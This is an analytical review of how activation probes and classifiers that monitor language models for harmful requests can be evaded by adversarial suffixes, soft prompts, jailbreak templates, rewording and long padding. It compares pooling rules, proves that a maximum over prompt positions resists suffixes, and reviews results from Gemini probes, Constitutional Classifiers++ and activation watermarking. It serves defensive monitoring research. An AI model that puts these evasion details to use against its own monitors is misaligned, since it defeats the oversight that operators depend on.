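| Jahed and Alouani | Real tokens, shared across cases | Weights of model and probes | Evasion of five task-drift probes | 93.9% on Phi-3, 99.6% on Llama 3 |
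| *Bounded Reachability &amp; Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* | Tightly limited embedding attack | Gradients | Evasion of a detector | 0 of 20 |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Soft prompt | Model weights | An answer without a refusal; no probe | 93.6% on new requests |
| Carlini and colleagues | Real tokens | Model weights | Finding a string known to exist; no probe | 11.1% with the better method |

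Only the two rows for Bailey and colleagues compare free vectors with real tokens on the same model and probes. They are evidence that both kinds of input can evade a harmfulness probe, and that free vectors did so more completely in this test. They can't be used to estimate how much of the difference is due to the tokens.

The two figures for Jahed and Alouani can be compared with each other, since both models faced the same kind of probe and the same criterion. Their 99.6% is harder to compare with the partial evasion of harmfulness probes, because the attacker in their task-drift study had gradients and didn't have to obtain a harmful answer. Either difference could account for much of the gap, so the gap doesn't show that text works better against task-drift probes than against harmfulness probes.

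The last two rows measure something different from the other rows. One is a 93.6% success rate against refusal training and the other is an 11.1% success rate on word puzzles, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the advantage of vectors over text. Schwinn and colleagues' result shows only that a search over vectors can be fast and effective, and Carlini and colleagues' result shows only that a search over text can fail where a solution exists.

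## Which token positions an added suffix can change

When a search fails to evade a probe, a better search may still succeed. But a defender can sometimes prove that nothing added after a request will stop the probe from flagging it. The proof depends on which token positions the probe scores and how it pools the scores. It works the same way whether the attacker adds real tokens or free vectors.

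### Why the maximum score cannot fall

Suppose a request fills positions 1 to *n* and an attacker appends a suffix at positions *n* + 1 to *n* + *m*. At the embedding layer, each position holds only its own vector, so the suffix changes nothing at positions 1 to *n*. Every later layer computes the activation at position *t* from the previous layer's activations at positions 1 to *t*, because the attention mask excludes later positions and the feedforward step uses position *t* alone. By induction, the suffix leaves the activations at positions 1 to *n* unchanged in every layer.

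A probe with fixed weights therefore gives these positions the same scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ with or without the suffix. The suffix only adds new scores to the list, and adding numbers to a list cannot lower its maximum:

max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *s*ₙ₊₁, …, *s*ₙ₊ₘ) ≥ max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

A request that triggers the alarm on its own still triggers it with the suffix added. This is true even if the attacker knows all the weights of the model and the probe, and whether the suffix is a readable sentence, gibberish or a soft prompt.

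In some models without attention, too, a suffix can't change the states at earlier tokens. Falcon-Mamba, the main model in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, is a state-space model, which computes its state at each token from only the previous state and the current input. A suffix can change earlier states in models that attend in both directions, such as T5's encoder.

Tokenisation creates a small exception. Characters attached directly to the end of a request may merge with its last word into different tokens. The guarantee then covers only the tokens before the merge.

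Bailey and colleagues cut recall to zero with a soft prompt that was also a suffix, but their result doesn't contradict the proof. Their answer-reading probes scored positions after the suffix. A prompt-reading probe could fail to flag the request only if the plain request had scored below its threshold, or if its decision depended on something other than the highest score in the prompt.

### Why a mean or a last-token score can fall

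Suppose a four-token request has the scores 1, 5, 3 and 2, and an attacker appends three tokens that score −4, −3 and −5. With invented thresholds, three common rules give these results:

| Rule | Threshold | Request alone | With the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 5: alarm | 5: alarm |
| Mean | 1 | 2.75: alarm | −0.14: silent |
| Last prompt token | 1 | 2: alarm | −5: silent |

The mean falls because the new tokens count as much as the old ones. If the request's *n* tokens average *S* and the suffix's *m* tokens average *c*, the mean of the whole prompt is

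(*nS* + *mc*) / (*n* + *m*)

As the suffix grows, this value moves from *S* towards *c* but never reaches it. A suffix can therefore prevent an alarm only if its own tokens average less than the threshold. If a ten-token request has a mean of 3 and the threshold is 1, seven added tokens that score −2 bring the mean down to 0.94, but no number of tokens scoring 1.5 will bring it below 1. An operator can thus set the threshold low enough that ordinary padding won't prevent an alarm, but tokens that an attacker chose for their very low scores still can.

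A score at the last prompt token has even less protection. In a chat service, this token is usually a formatting marker that the service adds after the user's text. The marker's activation is a convenient summary because it draws on the whole prompt through attention, but that includes the suffix, and the scores at the request's own positions don't count. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) found that monitors at the last prompt token can fail to detect suffixes.

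Developers use the last token because it often works best on ordinary prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares positions by F1, a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. On a Llama model, a detector at the last token scored 86.3, against 84.1 for an average over all tokens. But when the researchers added 200 benign tokens to jailbreak prompts, without searching for effective ones, the last-token score fell to 81.5. The first token scored 80.6, even though its activation depends on almost none of the request. When the researchers took the highest score over layers, F1 fell less, from 85.9 to 83.8. The guarantee covers a maximum over token positions, so it doesn't apply to this maximum over layers.

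Published jailbreak templates, which wrap a request in a story, a role or special instructions, cause larger losses. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained last-token probes for three models on plain harmful and benign prompts. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests. When Doda wrapped the same requests in templates, the probes caught 72.2% on Llama, 86.9% on Mistral and 63.6% on OLMo. Giving the probes up to 16 times as many internal dimensions didn't reliably help. For 279 of the missed prompts, Doda could locate the original request inside the template, and in every case the same probe gave a high score there.

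*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) suggests how a late activation can change while earlier evidence remains. An attention layer has many heads, which separately gather information from earlier positions. For two groups of heads, the study separated the contributions of tokens in the original harmful request from those of tokens in the attack template. The request tokens affected both groups about equally, while the template tokens strongly suppressed one group and activated the other. A late activation that depends mainly on the suppressed group could look harmless even though the model still represents the harmful request.

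Defenders can also use the last position's sensitivity to added text. *Prompted to Discriminate* describes adding a short classification prompt after the user's text to make the final activations more useful to a probe. The prompt improved every method of combining positions that the researchers tested. For one rule based on maximum scores, the average gains in AUROC were between 0.4 and 4.5 percentage points. A suffix that only offered the options A and B, with no stated classification goal, did almost as well on average as one that named the intent to look for. The added prompt can make a last-token probe more accurate, but its activations still depend on everything before it, so it doesn't guarantee that an attacker's suffix can't change what the probe reads.

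### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only requests that exceed the threshold without a suffix. If a probe catches 60% of plain harmful requests, no suffix can hide those 60%, but the other 40% stay below the threshold at the request's positions with or without a suffix.

It also covers only material that comes after the request. Text placed before the request or between its words can change the activations at all later positions, and a paraphrase replaces the request's tokens. On RWKV-6, another model without attention, Bosco and Srinivasan's detector fired on every plain harmful request but on none of the same requests inside a well-known role-play wrapper. The detector averages over positions, so the wrapper may have changed the request's activations or outweighed them in the average.

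Some pooling rules lose the guarantee because they rescale their weights when the prompt grows. An attention probe uses one learned vector to compute each token's weight and another to compute its score, and the weights must add up to one over the whole prompt. Suppose the request is a single token with a score of 5, and the suffix is a single token with a score of −3 but 20 times the weight. The pooled score is (5 − 60)/21, about −2.6. The request token's score hasn't changed, but its share of the total weight has fallen from 100% to under 5%.

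A harm-weighted pool is less exposed, because it derives each token's weight from the token's own score:

pooled score = Σ *w*ₜ*s*ₜ, with *w*ₜ = e^(τ*s*ₜ) / Σ e^(τ*s*ᵤ)

The second sum runs over all positions *u*, and the constant τ controls how much extra weight high scores get. At τ = 0 the pooled score is an ordinary mean, and as τ grows it approaches the maximum. With τ = 1, the four-token request above has a pooled score of 4.59. Adding the suffix that stopped the mean from flagging the request leaves this at 4.59 after rounding, because the suffix's tokens get almost no weight. Adding twenty tokens with a score of 3 would lower it to 3.49, because their scores are high enough to get some weight but lower than the request's highest token score.

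The same reasoning covers the other rules in use:

| How the probe combines positions | Can a suffix lower the result? |
|---|---|
| Maximum over the prompt | No |
| Highest average in a sliding window | No, if the request fills at least one window |
| Average of the eight highest windows | No, if the request fills at least eight windows |
| Mean over the prompt | Yes, with tokens that score below the current mean |
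| Harm-weighted pool | Yes, but tokens with very low scores have almost no effect |
| Attention weights | Yes, with a token that has a large weight and a low score |
| Last prompt token | Yes |

Benign text can raise the maximum just as an attacker's suffix can, so longer benign prompts trigger more false alarms. Suppose each benign token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. A benign prompt of 1,000 tokens will then trigger a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens about 63% of the time. An operator can raise the threshold to avoid this, but the guarantee will then cover fewer harmful requests.

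In Doda's experiments, taking the last-token probe's maximum score over all prompt positions flagged every jailbreak, but also every prompt in XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On Llama, these harmless prompts had an average maximum of 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 0.229 at the last token. This also weakens the finding that the probes gave high scores at the hidden requests, since they gave high scores somewhere in every harmless prompt too.

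Part of the problem may be that Doda trained the probes only on last-token activations and then applied them at every position. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested such a switch on truthfulness and sentiment probes. Taking the maximum over all tokens lowered AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. The study didn't train probes on all positions, so it doesn't show that a maximum must perform poorly. An operator who wants the guarantee should train the probe on the positions it will score, then check how many plain harmful requests exceed a threshold that flags acceptably few benign ones.

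Doda also tried modelling how activations change from token to token. This method compares how likely the whole sequence is under patterns learned from harmful prompts and under patterns learned from benign ones. It detected 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, and flagged only 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. But the method divides its score by the sequence length, so a long suffix could dilute the score as it would a mean. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool and leaves tests with adaptive attacks to future work.

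### A test of four detectors on the same suffix

Bosco and Srinivasan tested several pooling rules in a study of how models represent refusal. Their basic detector is a linear probe on Falcon-Mamba that averages over each prompt to make a single decision. If the probability of harm exceeds 0.5 (a score above zero), the system pushes the model's activations towards refusal while the model writes its answer.

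They first added ordinary benign sentences to harmful prompts. With two sentences the detector still fired, and only 2.5% of the answers were harmful. With more, it soon failed:

| Added sentences | Prompts that triggered the detector | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 19.0% |
| 6 | 30% | 67.0% |
| 8 | 6% | 90.0% |

The average score fell from 7.86 to −3.8, but benign prompts scored far lower, at about −23.7. When the researchers moved the threshold to about −18, where 1% of benign prompts would trigger a false alarm, the same detector flagged every padded prompt, even with 256 added sentences. The score had levelled off near zero, which they attribute to the average score of the padding. That fits the formula for the mean, but there may be a simpler explanation. The paper lists a limit of 128 prompt tokens for the detector, and if that limit applied in this test, most of the 256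 sentences never reached the probe.

The suffix that cut this detector's alarm rate from 1.00 to 0.00, and raised harmful answers from 6.7% to 95.0%, was optimised to lower the mean-pooled score. Three other versions of the detector, each with a threshold set at 1% false positives, fired on every one of the same prompts:

| Detector | Threshold | Alarm rate with the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Probability of 0.5 | 0.00 |
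| Mean | 1% false positives | 1.00 |
| Harm-weighted pool | 1% false positives | 1.00 |
| Maximum | 1% false positives | 1.00 |

The suffix lowered the median mean-pooled score by more than 15, but the median harm-weighted score changed by only 0.3 and stayed at about 46. The percentages of harmful answers are consistent with a test of 60 prompts, and a detector that catches every case in such a test could still have a true miss rate of almost 5%.

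Without a defence, Falcon-Mamba answered only about 10% of plain harmful requests but 95.0% of the prompts in this test, so the test prompts must already have contained a jailbreak. The suffix therefore only had to evade the detector. Bailey and colleagues' text suffixes also had to elicit the harmful answer, which may be one reason they only partly evaded detection.

Bosco and Srinivasan also ran a search aimed at the harm-weighted pool itself. The pool still fired on every prompt, and its median score did not fall. This is stronger evidence than a failed search usually provides, because there is a mathematical reason to expect failure when the suffix can't change the high scores at the request's own positions.

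The researchers describe the pool as unaffected by padding "by construction". This is slightly too strong, because the pool's weights sum to one over the whole prompt, so added tokens take some weight from the request. The size of the effect depends on τ. Suppose a single request token scores 46 and the pool's threshold is 6. With τ = 1, bringing the pooled score below the threshold would take more than 10¹⁹ suffix tokens, which is practically impossible. With τ = 0.1, about 600 well-chosen tokens would be enough. The researchers report that the pool behaved almost like a maximum in this test, which suggests that their τ was large enough. Taking the maximum gives the same protection against suffixes without depending on τ.

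They report no search aimed at the mean with the lower threshold, and they acknowledge that padding with extremely low scores could in principle still bring the mean below that threshold. Its perfect result is therefore evidence about a suffix made for a different threshold. The result for the maximum follows from the proof and holds for any suffix, provided that the plain requests exceeded the threshold.

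### Falcon-Mamba and a transformer

In another experiment, Bosco and Srinivasan optimised suffixes against models with refusal steering active. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and 1.0% of the answers were harmful, compared with 15.0% without the defence. On Mistral, a transformer, these suffixes lowered the detector's scores, and 15.3% of the answers under the defence were harmful, compared with 3.7% for suffixes optimised on the undefended model, over 300 attempts each.

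The detector was the weak point on Mistral. When the researchers kept the steering on all the time, without using the detector, only 2.3% of the answers to the adapted suffixes were harmful. But this also made the model refuse 69% of benign prompts.

The paper concludes that Falcon-Mamba's detector is more robust. The experiment can't show that state-space models are generally safer to monitor, because it compares only one model of each kind and different automatic judges scored the answers. The optimised suffix that reduced alarms to zero also worked on Falcon-Mamba, because the search for it directly targeted the mean-pooled score. Both models process text from left to right, so taking the maximum score over the prompt would give the same guarantee on either one.

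### Probes that score the start of the answer

Every answer token comes after the suffix, so the suffix can change all the activations that a probe on the answer uses. Such a probe is still useful because a harmful answer has to contain the harmful material at some point, even if the prompt disguises what the user wants.

A response-time probe gives its result after the model has generated a few tokens, early enough to stop the answer. It is meant to catch prefilling in particular, where the attacker writes the first words of the answer. Prefilled text can make the last position before generation look harmless to a probe, but it can't lower the maximum probe score over the request's tokens because, like a suffix, it comes after them.

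*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, published in June 2026, tested such a probe, but its results no longer count as evidence. In November 2026 the author added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. The paper had reported that the probe caught 65% of adapted attacks on Llama, with 30% of attempts still producing a harmful answer, and none on Mistral. The note also applies to the paper's much better results on ordinary prefilling.

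The note doesn't refute the paper's theoretical argument. According to that argument, a defence that intervenes only when an activation in a single layer looks different from benign ones will miss any attack whose activation looks benign there. This is true almost by definition, and it also applies to a linear response-time probe. The argument doesn't show that an attacker can find an input that looks benign in that layer and still gets a harmful answer.

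Other studies give some support for monitoring activations while the model answers. *TrajGuard* (2026) compares activations from jailbreak prompts with those from the resulting answers. The answers' activations moved towards those of openly malicious text as the model began to give concrete steps. A monitor based on this shift detected 95% of attacks on average across 12 jailbreak methods and added 5.2 milliseconds per token. Bailey and colleagues found that answer-reading probes caught more ordinary jailbreaks than prompt-reading ones, but their free vectors evaded both.

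A probe that scores only the first five tokens will also miss an answer that starts harmlessly and turns harmful later. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) avoids this by checking a random 20% of the generation steps, which worked much better than checking the finished answer once. If each step has an independent 20% chance of being checked, a harmful passage of ten tokens goes unchecked about 11% of the time, and one of 30 tokens about 0.1% of the time. Each check uses a second, safety-tuned version of the model, so it takes more compute than a probe, and it may still miss the harm.

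An operator can use both kinds of probe and raise an alarm if either one fires. The maximum over the prompt then keeps its guarantee against suffixes, and the answer-reading probe may catch paraphrases and wrappers that the guarantee doesn't cover. If each probe has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate can be as high as 2%. The operator may therefore have to raise both thresholds, and the guarantee will then cover fewer requests.

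## What tests of deployed probes show about text-only attackers

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker had more access than a customer of an ordinary chat service has. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published tests that used only text attacks against probes for their own commercial models, Gemini and Claude.

### Gemini's probes for cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues built probes that use activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble legitimate ones. For example, a student asking how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 would use many of the same technical terms as a criminal planning a similar break-in.

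The researchers trained the probes almost entirely on short prompts and tested them on other kinds of input. In one test, they hid the harmful request among code repositories, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In another, they used conversations that start harmlessly and turn malicious over several turns. They also applied published jailbreaks to new requests, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite requests as stories.

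The table lists percentage error rates for five probe designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a separate classifier with written instructions.

| Monitor | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long coding prompts | Missed, long attacks | Missed, attacks over several turns | Missed, published jailbreaks | Missed, story rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
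| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, highest sliding window | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The two designs that average over the whole input failed on long prompts. The researchers' preferred design, a sliding-window probe that applies attention weights within windows of ten tokens, missed only 3% of long attacks despite being trained without long prompts. An ordinary attention probe did about as well after training on long prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much.

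AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. Its design and the sliding-window probe differed too little in overall error to say which is better.

The running-average probe seems to do best against attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, too many for any operator to use it at that threshold. Every monitor in the study that kept false alarms below 2% on both sets of coding prompts missed at least 20% of the story rewrites.

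Attacks over several turns also remained difficult. The training data may be partly responsible, since it contained only 41 such attacks among 3,175 examples.

Miss rates depend heavily on how much weight the operator gives to false alarms. In an earlier version of the analysis, the researchers chose thresholds with missed attacks weighted a fifth as heavily as in the later version. With the earlier thresholds, the sliding-window design raised false alarms on 0.2% of short coding prompts, compared with 0.7% in the later version. But it missed 70% of story rewrites, compared with 42% later, and 39% of attacks over several turns, compared with 26%.

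### Feedback compared with repetition

The final test of story rewrites, which Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming", was hardly adaptive because it used single rewrites without feedback. They had first let an attacking model make up to ten attempts at each request, and told it after each one whether the attempt had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. Across 100 requests, this worked less well than repeating the first attempt the same number of times, so they dropped the feedback.

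The result suggests that an operator should count attempts as well as hide scores, because plain repetition was enough to find successes. Feedback could still help attackers, since the test covered only one way of using a language model and a better attacker might have learned more from it. An automatic search for better instructions to the attacking model raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

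The researchers write that their methods do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They recommend the probes as a low-compute part of a larger system, and Google has deployed probes of this kind.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe can pass difficult cases to a stronger monitor. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if its score is above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between.

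With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second monitor, this arrangement made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. At the setting with the fewest errors, the probe sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text and about 3% according to an appendix. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving because the margins of error are wide and the researchers chose the thresholds for this comparison on the test data.

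It is also unclear how much of the gain would help against a determined attacker. The overall error gives heavy weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, so it can fall without the system catching many more attacks. The second monitor, a language model, never receives prompts that score below the probe's lower threshold. An attacker who can push the score that low therefore evades both monitors, however good the language model is.

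### How Constitutional Classifiers++ divides the work

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's system for protecting against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past it by splitting up a request or disguising the answer, so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues responded with classifiers that judge the answer together with the prompt.

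Disguises of this kind make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Since the loss varies between disguises, an attacker can look for one that reduces accuracy less.

In the final system, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made by fine-tuning the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, before they become probabilities:

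final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe therefore affects the outcome twice. An attack that lowers the probe's score by 2 without affecting the classifier lowers the final score by 1.1, and may also keep the exchange from reaching the classifier.

The probe's threshold for sending an exchange to the classifier is much lower than it could be if the probe had to refuse exchanges on its own, which makes it harder for an attacker to stay below. During a month of real traffic, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier and the full system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred exchanges that reached the classifier ended in a refusal.

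This was a shadow deployment, in which the system ran alongside the live service for measurement. It shows how often the system would have refused, but nobody knows how many harmful exchanges it missed in the same traffic.

The researchers also tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming (organised attack testing). With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against a probe that used all layers. That nearly matched the classifier based on Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the attackers couldn't adapt them to this probe.

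Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated, which suggests that they tend to miss different attacks. However, the researchers chose the best mix for each pair on the same exchanges they used for testing, so the measured gain may be slightly too high.

### What the red teaming found

For the full test, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Participants accessed the defended model through an API and made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours.

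The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk success if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants found one such attack after 30 hours of work. Nobody found an attack that drew out that much detail on all eight questions.

The table compares the final system with three earlier ones. The cost is the extra computing each system needs, relative to the oldest.

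| System | Relative cost | High-risk successes | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is large. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1% of the cost of running the model.

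The improvement in robustness is much less certain. If attempts were independent and the true success rate matched the third system's, a test of 198,000 attempts would find at most one success about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions partway through. The results are compatible with a more robust system, but they mainly show that adding a probe made the system much cheaper to run without an obvious loss of protection.

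The refusal rate rose slightly when the probe was added, from 0.036% to 0.050%. The paper compares the new rate with the 0.38% that an earlier paper reported for the original classifiers. Its own version of those classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement over that version is smaller.

Whether testing finds a successful attack also depends on who is doing the testing. In the reward programme, nobody found an attack that made the third system answer all eight questions in detail. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find such attacks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The same could happen with the final system.

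The attempt count includes only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a rule Anthropic used to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. A refusal rate above 5% is at least a hundred times the rate on ordinary traffic, so an operator who reviews accounts with many refusals could notice attackers like these well before their 30th hour. The operator would not see any refusals from someone testing an open copy of a monitor on their own computer.

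An attack can also succeed without defeating the probe. During development, Anthropic found that software faults could let harmful exchanges through, for example if a classifier did not run as intended. Tests of the probe alone would miss such faults.

### A probe with a secret direction

Aremu and colleagues designed activation watermarking to protect monitors on openly released models from no-box attackers, who know the method but can't query the deployed monitor or learn its secret key. Such an attacker can look for the direction an ordinary probe uses, because that direction already separates harmful from benign activations in the public model.

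Activation watermarking instead uses the key to choose a random direction *w*, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards *w* when it writes a harmful answer and away from *w* when it writes a benign one. A second term in the training loss penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities to keep its answers much the same.

To monitor an answer, the operator measures how closely each activation *h* points in the secret direction:

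similarity = *w*·*h* / (|*w*| |*h*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The monitor averages it over the answer, giving later tokens more weight because harmful answers tend to become more explicit. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles, so an attacker who guesses a key and lowers the answer's similarity to the resulting direction won't necessarily lower its similarity to the real one.

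The main tests used Qwen2.5 7B. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor caught at a 1% false positive rate. Qwen3Guard is a separate language model that classifies text, and the ordinary probe used the same training data and layers as the watermark.

| Text attack | Qwen3Guard | Ordinary probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings and other fixed disguises | 39% | 67% | 54% |
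| Nested stories | 23% | 14% | 33% |
| Translation | 61% | 38% | 66% |
| Automatic search, ignoring the monitor | 12% | 25% | 32% |
| Automatic search against a substitute monitor | 21% | 7% | 63% |

The ordinary probe's result in the last row suggests that keeping its weights private may give little protection. The attacker trained an independent probe and searched for text that would evade it. The resulting text evaded the deployed probe, which the attacker never queried, 93% of the time. Bailey and colleagues had already found that evasion carried over between probes trained on the same data.

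The same kind of search evaded the watermark only 37% of the time, less than half its rate against any other monitor tested. The rate varied from 24% to 59% depending on the pair of keys. Searching against four substitute keys at once didn't help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates passed all four, and six of those 16 also passed a fifth key.

However, these figures overstate the protection, because an attacker can ignore the monitor. The search that ignored it evaded the watermark 68% of the time, much more often than the search against a substitute. If the two rates are comparable, an attacker who has read the paper would choose to ignore the monitor. In their worst results in the table, the watermark missed 68% of harmful answers, Qwen3Guard 88% and the ordinary probe 93%. The watermark is still an improvement on the other two, but its miss rate is well over half of theirs.

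These figures are miss rates among harmful answers. Aremu and colleagues also measured how often an attack both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection, using text prepared on a watermarked Mistral model and sent unchanged to Qwen. Without a monitor, 12% to 32% of attempts produced a harmful answer, depending on the attack. With the watermark, 0.2% to 13.2% produced one undetected. Someone attacking a service that runs a private model would also have to prepare text on a different model, although this test used two open models of roughly the same size.

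Fine-tuning lowered scores on most of seven standard benchmarks. The largest drop was 2.2 percentage points, in writing code. The method also assumes that the attacker can't see when the monitor flags an answer. If the service blocks each flagged answer, the attacker learns the monitor's decision and can keep trying, and the experiments don't cover that case. An operator who wants this protection must therefore let some harmful answers through and deal with them afterwards. The operator probably also has to keep the tuned weights private, because anyone who had them could estimate the secret direction by comparing activations on harmful and benign answers.

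### Trigger words and ways of asking

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Findings of the ACL* 2026) argues that many probes have learned to recognise how harmful requests are usually worded. An attacker may not need any search to evade such a probe.

Probes were trained on the last-token activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of benign prompts. They were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. Some of these probes were also tested on two other collections of harmful prompts, and caught between 0% and 43% of those prompts.

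A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this drop. One probe flagged about 10% of the benign prompts in a new collection but none of the harmful prompts in one of the new harmful collections, so it scored the flagged benign prompts higher than all of those harmful ones.

Three further tests examined what the probes had learned. In the first, a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases classified 84% to 100% of prompts correctly within the same collections, so wording alone was enough to tell the collections apart. This doesn't prove that the probes used the wording, since two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

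In the second, more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased some of them without changing their meaning, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of the rephrased versions as harmless. The form of a request evidently had a large effect on its score.

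In the third test, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Tsatsos also found many false alarms on requests that only sounded dangerous.

The tests with harmless content measure false alarms, not missed attacks. They make it plausible that rewording can evade a probe, because a probe that relies on a familiar form may overlook a harmful request in an unfamiliar one. The low recall on other harmful collections is better evidence that probes miss such requests, although those collections weren't written to evade detection. The story rewrites that got past Gemini's probes are consistent with this explanation, but Kramár and colleagues didn't test why they worked.

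Wang and colleagues' results show a weakness in probes trained on only one harmful and one benign collection, but don't establish their broader conclusion that the weakness is inherent in probing. Each probe's two collections differed in style as well as in harm, so nothing in the training discouraged it from using style. Linear, nonlinear and earlier-layer probes all failed in similar ways, but they shared this kind of training data. The language models themselves classified 96% to 100% of the prompts correctly when asked directly, so they could evidently distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones, even though the probes had not learned to use that difference.

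A later study suggests that better-matched data can help. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tested probes that judge whether an assistant's reply could injure someone. In three of the four test collections, each prompt appeared once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that recognised only the prompt's topic would do no better than chance. Probes trained on examples from the test collections reached an average AUROC of at least 0.984.

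These probes classified replies, which may have their own telltale wording, so the study doesn't refute the findings on prompts. When probes trained on one kind of conversation were tested on real examples of the other kinds, the median AUROC was only 0.75. An operator may therefore improve a probe more by adding a new kind of conversation to its training data than by adding more examples of a kind already there.

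Attackers can also automate the search for such gaps. In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) found that prompted language models could, without using gradients, expose failures in a probe for high-stakes conversations, mostly after feedback on earlier attempts.

### The missing comparison with free vectors

None of these studies tried embeddings, soft prompts and text on the same deployed probe, and their error rates can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Kramár and colleagues report the share of attack prompts that a probe missed, Cunningham and colleagues report the number of broadly successful attacks per attempt, and Aremu and colleagues mainly report the share of harmful answers that escaped detection. The same probe could even have both one success in 198,000 attempts and a miss rate of 42% on story rewrites. The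 first figure includes every failed attempt, and an attempt succeeds only if it draws detailed answers to most of eight questions. The second covers a prepared set of rewrites and doesn't measure the other defences around the probe.

It would be just as misleading to compare either figure with the 0% recall that Bailey and colleagues got with free vectors. They attacked a small open model and had full access to the probe, while the companies' red-teamers faced larger models, different training data and, in Anthropic's case, a second classifier.

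An operator could run a matched comparison of vector and text attacks privately, by feeding vectors into a test copy of the model. The test should include two text searches, one with the same access as the vector search and one without gradients. Comparing the two would show how much of any gap between vectors and ordinary red teaming comes from the attacker's knowledge of the model.
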